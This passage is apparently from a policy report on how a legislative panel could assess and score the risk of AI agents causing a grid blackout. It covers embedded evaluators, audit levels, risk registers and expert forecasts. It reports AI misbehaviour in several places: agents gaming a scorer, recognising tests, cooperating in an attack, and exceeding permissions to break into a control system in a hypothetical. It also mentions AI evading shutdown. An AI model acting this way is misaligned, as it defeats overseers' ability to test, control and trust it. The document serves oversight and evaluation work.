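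OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to begin in early December, of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

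Transluce itself points out that none of this amounts to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the evaluators Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what it covers.

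OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible organisations, but says that it has not kept Altman's promise. That seems fair. The pilots are a real improvement on testing a finished model, and their results will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the announcement was.

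An outage panel needs comparable evidence from several companies, and an earlier exercise by METR is encouraging. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then one public report after the companies had approved the non-public information in it. A company has less to fear from disclosure if its rivals disclose the same things, so the panel should send every developer the same request.

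### Access that the law requires

Illinois's law on frontier AI requires outside audits, so a developer can't simply refuse to let an auditor in. But the auditor's standard may not mention power cuts, and a legislature elsewhere would have no automatic right to the auditor's working papers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would replace such state duties with federal ones.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through a technical interface, or for the source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent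 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would be only partly useful to an outage panel outside Europe. They apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company runs only in its own laboratories. Commission officials also have to protect the trade secrets they learn, so they couldn't simply forward a file to a foreign legislature. The panel could still ask every developer for copies of the documents it has already given the Commission. Because those documents would already have been collected, a company would find it awkward to argue that providing them was too much work.

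The panel can itself seek evidence through a subpoena from the energy committee. A subpoena can obtain records that a company would not volunteer, and a company that ignores it risks being held in contempt. But the process is slow if the company goes to court. A subpoena also covers only existing documents and witnesses the panel knows about, and the panel may want the company to run a new test. It is probably most useful as a threat, because an engineer who knows that the committee can demand the logs can make a good case to her company's lawyers for handing them over in the second week.

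### Assurance levels

Readers need to know how much of a report relies on the company's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to show this. Auditors at higher levels see more, assume less and look at the whole company instead of a single system. The last column below gives invented examples of sentences that could truthfully appear in an outage report at each level.

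| Level | What the auditors do | Possible today? | What a public report could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this matches the best current practice | "This agent exceeded its permissions in 12 of our 400 test runs. The company told us that it sells the same version." |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | "The company's monitoring covered the internal uses we sampled, and its incident log included every incident we knew of from other sources." |
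| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust, across all the relevant systems and procedures | Not yet | "We confirmed for ourselves, throughout the company, that agents cannot reach outside networks without a person's approval." |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusion | Not yet | "The company has not concealed a model or an incident that would alter our estimate." |

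Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They list research that might make the two highest levels feasible, but the outage panel can't wait for that research to be done.

The limits of AAL-1 and AAL-2 affect negative findings most. Readers can believe auditors who saw an agent break into a replica substation without trusting the company, but if the auditors saw no break-ins, readers have to trust that the company supplied the right model and the complete logs. The panel should avoid sentences like "No serious incident has occurred", which only an audit at AAL-4 could support. It could say instead that it found no serious incident in the records it received, and describe how it checked them.

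An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For the outage panel, a finding might lapse when a developer gives the agent a new tool or releases a successor.

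### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators who take no fee can still be indebted to the companies they assess. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free model use. Transluce has similar terms with OpenAI. This is much better than a fee, because nobody can keep free model use as personal income. But METR could not have analysed the Hugging Face data in six days without the free use, and a company could punish a harsh evaluator by offering less next time. The outage panel should pay for its own model use, which would cost $2 million for five investigations at $400,000 each.

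Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A company can reasonably hire experts to improve its models, but a legislature shouldn't count the results as an independent assessment.

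Assessors' rights to publish have improved over a few months. METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and had no independent right to disclose redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. At Anthropic, METR could also list the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

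Under its terms, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it can give them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That restriction would be a serious problem for an outage panel. If it had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public might have heard about only the roughly 5 per cent of agents that ran on a released model.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is right for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. But without a fixed limit, the company could keep a finding from the public for as long as it says it is working on a fix.

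All these evaluators also need the companies to invite them back, and a small organisation that only tests frontier models can't easily survive losing access. Nobody has shown that METR or the others have softened a finding for this reason, and Apollo's terms say that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a result is unfavourable. But readers can't see criticisms that an evaluator chose to leave out. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

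### The OpenAI dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email.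 She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI rejects this account. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outsiders. OpenAI has kept working with METR, although Balesni and Korbak had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop.

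The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who misuses confidential information, and it may have good legal reasons for not publishing the details. But Korbak's former colleagues don't know the details either. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the cautious ones will say as little as possible, whether or not OpenAI treated Korbak fairly. METR declined to comment to NPR, possibly because of confidentiality duties, but an evaluator that relies on OpenAI for access is also in a bad position to defend the company's former staff.

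The outage panel can reduce this problem by agreeing with the company in advance, in writing, on what employees may tell the panel. That would also protect the company, because an employee who then gave secrets to anyone else would have no excuse.

### Why test results may not predict behaviour in use

Even with complete access and brave witnesses, the panel would have trouble turning test results into a probability. Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times in a replica of a grid network, and it never exceeds its permissions. If the chance of a breach in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.003. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the test therefore can't exclude a rate of up to three breaches in 1,000 runs. If power companies ran the agent 100,000 times a year, the clean result would be consistent with 300 breaches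 a year, though most would probably do no damage.

This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the replica as on a real network. Models increasingly recognise tests, which Apollo gives as one reason that testing a finished model isn't enough. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read a paper about their test and drawn partly wrong conclusions about how the scorer would judge them. An agent that suspects it is being watched may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the test would understate the danger.

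Tests can overstate it as well. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks and turned off some of its safeguards against cyberattacks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which pushed the agents towards cheating. A power company wouldn't do any of this on purpose, but people often set impossible tasks by accident, for example by asking an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change.

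The number of agents in the replica also matters. Agents that cooperated in July reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testers would miss this if they ran only one agent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so the panel shouldn't assume that better tests will arrive in time.

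The best remedy is to compare test results with records of ordinary use. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of test runs but 0.01 per cent of real tasks, the panel can look for the reason for the gap. Real tasks may be easier, or the company's monitoring may be missing most of the breaches. The panel would need the incident logs and some interviews to find out which.

### A minimum access agreement for the outage panel

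The board should send every frontier developer the same short agreement during the eight weeks it spends choosing the panel. If the panel had to negotiate with each company after starting work, it could lose several of its ten weeks. The terms below are based on the best parts of the 2026 arrangements.

1. The company lets the panel's testers run its most capable released model and the most capable one in internal use, and see the models' reasoning. Results about both can appear in the public report.
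2. The company supplies its record of every case in the past two years in which an agent exceeded its permissions, together with the total number of tasks its agents performed. The panel, not the company, draws the samples that it reads in full.
3. The panel chooses whom to interview. Managers and company lawyers stay out of the room, and the company promises in writing not to punish anyone for answering the panel's questions or for contacting the panel first.
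4. A senior researcher privately briefs the panel on how capable and how widely used the company expects its agents to be over the next five years. The report gives only the range across all the companies.
5. The board pays for computing. Panel members and testers accept no money from a developer and don't work for one until a year after the report comes out.
6. The company has ten working days to correct facts and ask for redactions. It can't ask for changes to the panel's judgements.
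7. The company answers every request within five working days, and the panel treats silence as a refusal.

The panel's testers would read the company's most sensitive files on its premises, using its devices. The company could ask the panel to redact a passage only if the passage would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or identify a private person. If the panel disagreed, a referee with a security clearance, chosen jointly by the two co-chairs, would decide within three days. Cleared legislators from both parties would get the full text. Suppose an agent defeats a control in 3 of 200 runs. The public report would give that number and the type of control, and the full version would explain how the agent did it. If the company needed time to repair the control, it could delay the explanation, but not the number or the publication date.

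The report would include a table of every request, with the company's answer, the reason it gave and the panel's view of how much a refusal mattered. An entry might read: "Company B declined to supply its incident records for internal agents, citing security. Members could not check its claim that no such agent had reached an outside network." Company B may be protecting a customer, so the panel shouldn't assume it is hiding a serious incident. But ignoring the refusal would reward companies for withholding bad news, so members should be free to widen the range of their estimates and should say so when they do.

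If a company refused to hand over records, the co-chairs could ask the board's party leaders for a subpoena the same week. A company that rejected the whole agreement would appear in the table with every request marked as refused, next to rivals that had cooperated.

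## Scoring frontier AI in a national risk register

If the outage panel told the legislature that the risk was 7 per cent, few members would know whether to be alarmed. They could judge it more easily by comparing it with the chance of a severe flood or another pandemic, estimated in the same way. Several governments keep a list that allows this comparison, usually called a national risk register. The UK has published one since 2008 and explains its method in unusual detail.

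### How the UK compiles its list

The UK government keeps two versions of its list of national risks. Ministries and local emergency planners use the classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, to decide what to prepare for. The public version is the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

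Officials first ask experts inside and outside government which risks belong on the list. They aim for a representative range rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of electricity. The department that handles the subject day to day then becomes the risk's owner and scores it.

The owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. For river flooding, this is two weeks of floods in a large urban area, with some essential services lost for several weeks. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) encourages owners to consult scientists, intelligence agencies and industry at this stage. The choice of scenario matters because a department that describes a milder disaster will give it a lower impact and a higher likelihood.

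Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For accidents, officials can often use past data and models. For attacks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine these into one percentage.

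The owner also scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. These scores produce one overall impact score, which is separate from the likelihood score. The thresholds below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), including the overlaps in the casualties column.

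| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

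Each step up the likelihood scale means a risk is roughly five times as likely, but the words that go with the numbers are less helpful. In its 2026 guide, the government describes a pandemic's 5–25 per cent chance as "high", but on the scale its intelligence analysts use, the same range is "highly unlikely". Both descriptions make sense, since a 10 per cent chance is high for a disaster and low for most other things. But rival politicians could accurately describe the same score and leave voters with opposite impressions, so the outage panel should always print the percentage.

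Panels of outside and government experts then review the scores. An independent chair leads each panel, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The experts can point out inconsistent scores and weak evidence, but the department still owns the risk. The scores also get a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events that could change the result. In the public register, lines extending from a dot on a grid show how uncertain a score is.

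The government groups the most sensitive risks before publication and prints only the average score of each group. In the 2025 edition, cyberattacks on infrastructure appear together as a moderate risk with a likelihood of 5–25 per cent. In 2023, the cybersecurity news site The Record pointed out that the worst-case cyberattack in the same grouping would shut down the whole electricity transmission system, an outcome the register rates as catastrophic when listed separately. If four attacks in a group have impact scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2, their average is 3, so a reader might plan for 200 deaths when one of the attacks could kill more than 1,000.

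### Where AI appears in the latest edition

The UK does not give AI its own risk score. It separates acute risks, which are sudden events like a fire, from chronic ones, which do damage gradually, and it classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on AI. The government uses a separate method for chronic risks because it thinks probabilities work less well for slow, systemic problems.

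The register treats AI as something that makes other risks worse. At each update, departments must show how AI affects their acute risks. The 2026 guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks in July, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three have a likelihood of 5–25 per cent and a moderate impact.

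In February, the government received a written question about whether the next edition would include scenarios where humans lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, answered that such scenarios were in a separate AI Risk Register kept by the science department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The department has not published its scores, so the British public can't see whether officials have estimated the risk the legislature in the example is asking about.

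A good argument for treating AI this way is that hospitals need the same backup generators in a blackout whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent caused it. If the purpose of the list is to prepare for emergencies, a separate entry for each cause would add little. But a legislature also wants to know how to prevent the blackout, which depends on the cause. Backup generators, for example, don't stop an AI agent from exceeding its permissions.

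The chronic label also fits less well than it once did. When AI first appeared in the register in 2023, the government's examples of possible harm were misinformation and lost competitiveness, which are both gradual. The 2025 edition repeated these examples word for word. The attack on Hugging Face, carried out by several hundred agents over a few days, was an acute event by any normal definition, but the 2026 edition came out in the same month, too early to take account of it.

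### The critics and what the government changed

The most damaging criticism of the method arose from the pandemic. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks concluded that the country was not ready for a serious disaster (Behr, *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?*). In a later debate on the report, a member recalled an official's claim that other governments saw the British assessment as a "gold standard" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The committee had also heard that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, but about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

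The committee thought officials didn't look far enough ahead and gave too little attention to unlikely disasters. It also objected to the secrecy, which kept outside experts from finding mistakes and local responders from planning properly. It wanted an independent office for preparedness, led by a chief risk officer.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the government and urged officials to explore uncertainty, state their assumptions openly and welcome challenge. It also criticised their reliance on a single scenario for each risk. The Covid-19 Inquiry made the same criticism in 2024, because Britain had planned mainly for influenza and its plan was poorly suited to Covid-19.

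The government accepted much of this. From 2022, it assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. It now uses several scenarios for some risks, and the pandemic assessment covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Officials can update scores whenever the evidence changes, and the government has published its analysis of chronic risks. But it did not create the independent office, and civil servants who answer to ministers still do the scoring. The register is therefore not an independent assessment, even if the experts who challenge it are good.

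Another weakness of the scale for frontier AI is that its extreme categories are very broad. The top impact score starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would score the same as one that killed ten million. The lowest likelihood category, "under 0.2 per cent", covers both a one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-million chance. People who worry that AI could kill most of humanity disagree with their critics almost entirely about events in these two categories, and the register would put all of those events in the same corner of the grid.

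### The American assessment of catastrophic risks

The United States has tried to assess such extreme events directly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, by the Republican senator Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, which passed the House by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11. Most members were voting on defence, so these margins are weak evidence of what they thought of the Act, but neither party objected to it strongly enough to remove it.

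The Act told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously set back or end human civilisation over the next 30 years. The assessment had to cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, carried it out and published it in October 2024. They chose AI as the emerging technology to study.

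RAND concluded that the combined risk had been growing because of human activity. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date old eruptions, so RAND could estimate roughly how often these natural disasters happen. AI has no comparable record, and RAND gave no probability for it. Instead, it described how AI might destabilise governments and infrastructure, or take important decisions out of human hands. Its main conclusion was that AI amplifies other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics.

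RAND's conclusion is close to the British position, though RAND used a different method and looked much further ahead. This agreement is some evidence that the position is right. But the position is also convenient for any assessor, because if AI only amplifies other risks, nobody has to score it separately.

The Act also required a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it, but there is little public sign of either. In March 2025, President Trump separately ordered officials to draw up a national risk register for infrastructure within 240 days. The register has played no visible part in this year's debate about AI. Both parties in Congress accepted the Act, but they make little use of the serious study it required, possibly because the study contains no estimate for them to argue about.

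### Other ways to do it

The Dutch government gives more of the work to outsiders. A network of research institutes, including the national public health institute and the Clingendael Institute for international relations, writes and scores the scenarios. The institutes use five levels of likelihood and impact, and measure harm against national interests such as physical safety, the economy and political stability. Early versions of the method also recalculated the ranking with different weights on each kind of harm, to check whether people with different priorities would get a different list.

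An outage panel should copy that check. A conservative might care most about security and a social democrat about the effect on poor households, but if the outage ranks above flooding under both sets of priorities, they can agree on that ranking without settling their disagreement about values. The Dutch institutes still depend on government contracts, though a minister would find it harder to pressure several institutes than one department.

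In September 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a report on frontier AI. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists the five priority threats: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misaligned AI, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The institute thinks AI could surpass humans at all cognitive tasks within five years. It wants binding rules and tests of whole systems, including the people and organisations around a model. It also warns that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor rather than proven engineering.

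The institute sees broad consensus on "the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk". British officials should be careful with that phrase, because their intelligence scale uses almost the same words for a 40–50 per cent chance. The institute probably meant only that catastrophe is plausible, but a newspaper could easily report the 40–50 per cent figure, and a sceptic could then attack the institute for a claim it never made.

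### Scoring the outage example

The legislature's question doesn't fit easily into the British method. The risk first needs an owner and a name, which could be "Loss of electricity caused by an AI agent acting without authorisation". The science department has the loss-of-control scenarios, but the energy department is probably the better owner because it knows how engineers restore power. A testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute could supply the evidence about agents.

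Officials would then have to decide whether the risk is malicious. In this example, nobody orders the agent to attack, so the risk looks more like an accident, and officials would assess it over five years. But agents are changing quickly, and rapid change is the government's reason for assessing attacks over only two years.

The choice of time period can change the score. If the chance of an outage is 10 per cent over five years and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.9^(2/5), or about 4 per cent. The outage would score 4 over five years and 3 over two. If agents become more dangerous over time, the two-year figure would be lower still. The panel should use five years because that is the period the legislature asked about.

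In this scenario, an AI agent doing maintenance for a regional electricity network company lacks the permissions it needs to finish. It breaks into the control system and disconnects several substations, leaving a million homes without power for two days in winter.

There is decent evidence for scoring the impact because big blackouts have happened. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. That is about 55 deaths per million customers, which would score 3. If the outage cost £400 for every home affected (an invented figure), the total would be £400 million, which also scores 3. Mild weather could lower the score for deaths to 2, and a failure of water and telephones could raise the score for harm to 4, but 3 is reasonable, with moderate confidence.

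The panel could estimate the likelihood of a blackout by dividing the path to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. The nuclear industry has used methods like this since the 1970s. The ranges below are invented, but sensible experts might defend each one.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts by agents each year to enter a power network's control system | 1 | 20 | Incident logs from developers and power companies |
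| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 5% | Tests on replica networks |
| Share of successful break-ins that cause the full scenario | 2% | 5% | Operators' drills and past cyberattacks |
| Chance of at least one such outage in five years | 0.1% | 22% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 | |

To get the last percentage, the panel multiplies the three estimates by five years to find the expected number of outages, *n*. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*). The low estimates give *n* = 5 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the high ones give *n* = 5 × 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. Modest disagreements about each step therefore multiply into a difference of more than 200 times, and the risk could receive any score from 1 to 4.

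The last step has the best evidence. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. This suggests that keeping a million homes without power for two days is much harder than getting into a control room. Tests on a replica network would narrow the range for the second step, though agents may behave differently if they recognise the test.

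The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate, because the panel has to guess how many agents power companies and everyone else will be running in five years and how well developers will control them. Even complete logs would cover only the past two years, and no test available today can predict either.

The list of steps may also be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the nuclear method works when engineers can identify most failures in advance. Frontier AI is too general for them to do that. Instead of entering the control system, an agent might trick an employee into opening a switch, or it might corrupt the forecasts that operators use to balance supply. Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on the best way to model AI risks, even though the EU's code of practice expects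 developers to use "state of the art" methods.

The calculation also treats each attempt as independent. If several power companies use the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Attempts can also be linked when agents cooperate, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. The true value could therefore exceed the high estimate.

At this stage, an honest published score would be an impact of 3 and a likelihood of anywhere from 1 to 4, with low confidence. That would look odd, but the UK has already published a similar entry. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its new entry for a large digital outage gives a likelihood of anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

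The panel can narrow its range by questioning experts in a structured way, but the range might still cross the boundary between two scores. An estimate of 4 to 10 per cent, for instance, covers scores 3 and 4. The panel shouldn't pick one just to keep the grid tidy, since the difference between them would look like a fivefold change in danger.

At this point, the register is most useful as a check on the panel's judgement. In 2025, the UK put the chance of an accidental failure of a regional electricity network at 1–5 per cent over five years, and also rated the impact as moderate. The scenarios aren't identical, but a member who argues for 20 per cent should be able to explain why AI agents are at least four times as likely as ordinary accidents to black out a region, and one who argues for 0.1 per cent should be able to explain why they are so much less likely to.

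### Agreement or inattention

The British method has survived a change of government. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the 2023 edition of the register, which the Conservatives published, and Labour kept the same likelihood bands in 2025. The tone in Parliament is also friendly. When the Conservative MP David Reed opened a debate on national resilience in June 2026, he praised Jarvis, the Labour minister responding (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

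This could reflect real agreement, but few politicians seem to be paying attention. Later that month, a Commons question on resilience planning led the minister to describe the national assessment and drew seven contributions from four speakers, according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). The register is for emergency planners, and no party has to vote on it. A high score doesn't automatically cost anybody money or stop a company from selling a product.

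Some MPs object to what the government leaves out. In April, the Green MP Siân Berry and three others, from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, wrote to a minister and two committee chairs. No Conservative signed the letter. Berry (2026) argues that the register omits the danger that foreign governments could use their legal powers over technology companies to cut Britain off from services it depends on. The four MPs also wanted the full analysis behind several chronic risks, including AI, and complained that secrecy was holding back public debate.

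They complained about omissions and secrecy but didn't dispute any particular score. They couldn't have disputed the AI score, because the government hasn't published one. On this evidence, the parties have mostly overlooked the register, at least on AI. A House of Lords committee on national resilience may draw more attention to it. The committee was due to report by 30 November, according to Hazards Forum (2026).

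A score would be harder to agree on if it had consequences. If a likelihood of 4 obliged AI developers to pay for backup power at hospitals, they would hire experts to argue for a 3, and politicians who opposed the charge would probably cite those experts. The legislature in the example could prepare for this by adopting the British bands before the panel produces an estimate, while neither party knows which side of a boundary it would prefer. It should then have the panel, rather than a ministry, do the scoring.

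## Reaching a judgement when experts disagree

The outage panel's ten members can read the same logs, watch the same tests and still give very different probabilities. The step-by-step calculation already gave a range of 0.1 to 22 per cent. More discussion might narrow that range, but the best experiment on the subject suggests the effect would be small.

### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes an attempt to settle the dispute about AI risk by having both sides work on it together. In spring 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in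 forecasting tournaments. The 11 worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but arguments made during the project don't explain all of that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

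Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also agreed on more than the medians suggest. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent.

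The sceptics and the worried group differed mostly in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous AI system in the real world.

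The institute asked both groups for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best that the 22 people identified in two months was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

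The average is small partly because the most persuasive events are unlikely. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25 per cent and thinks a reassuring event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The average of those two figures, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 25 per cent, since otherwise she should change her estimate today.

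The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An assessment that answers only one group's questions may therefore not change the other group's views. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, so a respected sceptic who becomes worried, or a respected worried expert who becomes sceptical, could persuade more people than another test.

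The experiment was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so a typical group of experts would probably be less divided. The outage question should also be easier to answer than the question of humanity's fate in 2100, because it covers five years and a physical system that engineers understand. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the real demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they could have seen in 2023.

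### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

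Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 16 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters over about five years. This calculation is rough, but it covers nearly the same period as the outage question. The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

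The outage panel could use these figures as a check. The winter blackout in its scenario might kill about 55 people, just enough to count as one of the institute's events. A member who gives the blackout alone a 20 per cent chance therefore rates it as more likely than the median forecaster rated all AI disasters of that size combined. She may be right, especially since the forecasters hadn't seen the July attack, but she should be able to explain why.

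For much larger disasters, the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, the median expert sees a 0.08 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 2 per cent chance by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. So two experts could agree about the danger of a given AI system and still report very different probabilities, because one expects that system to exist much sooner.

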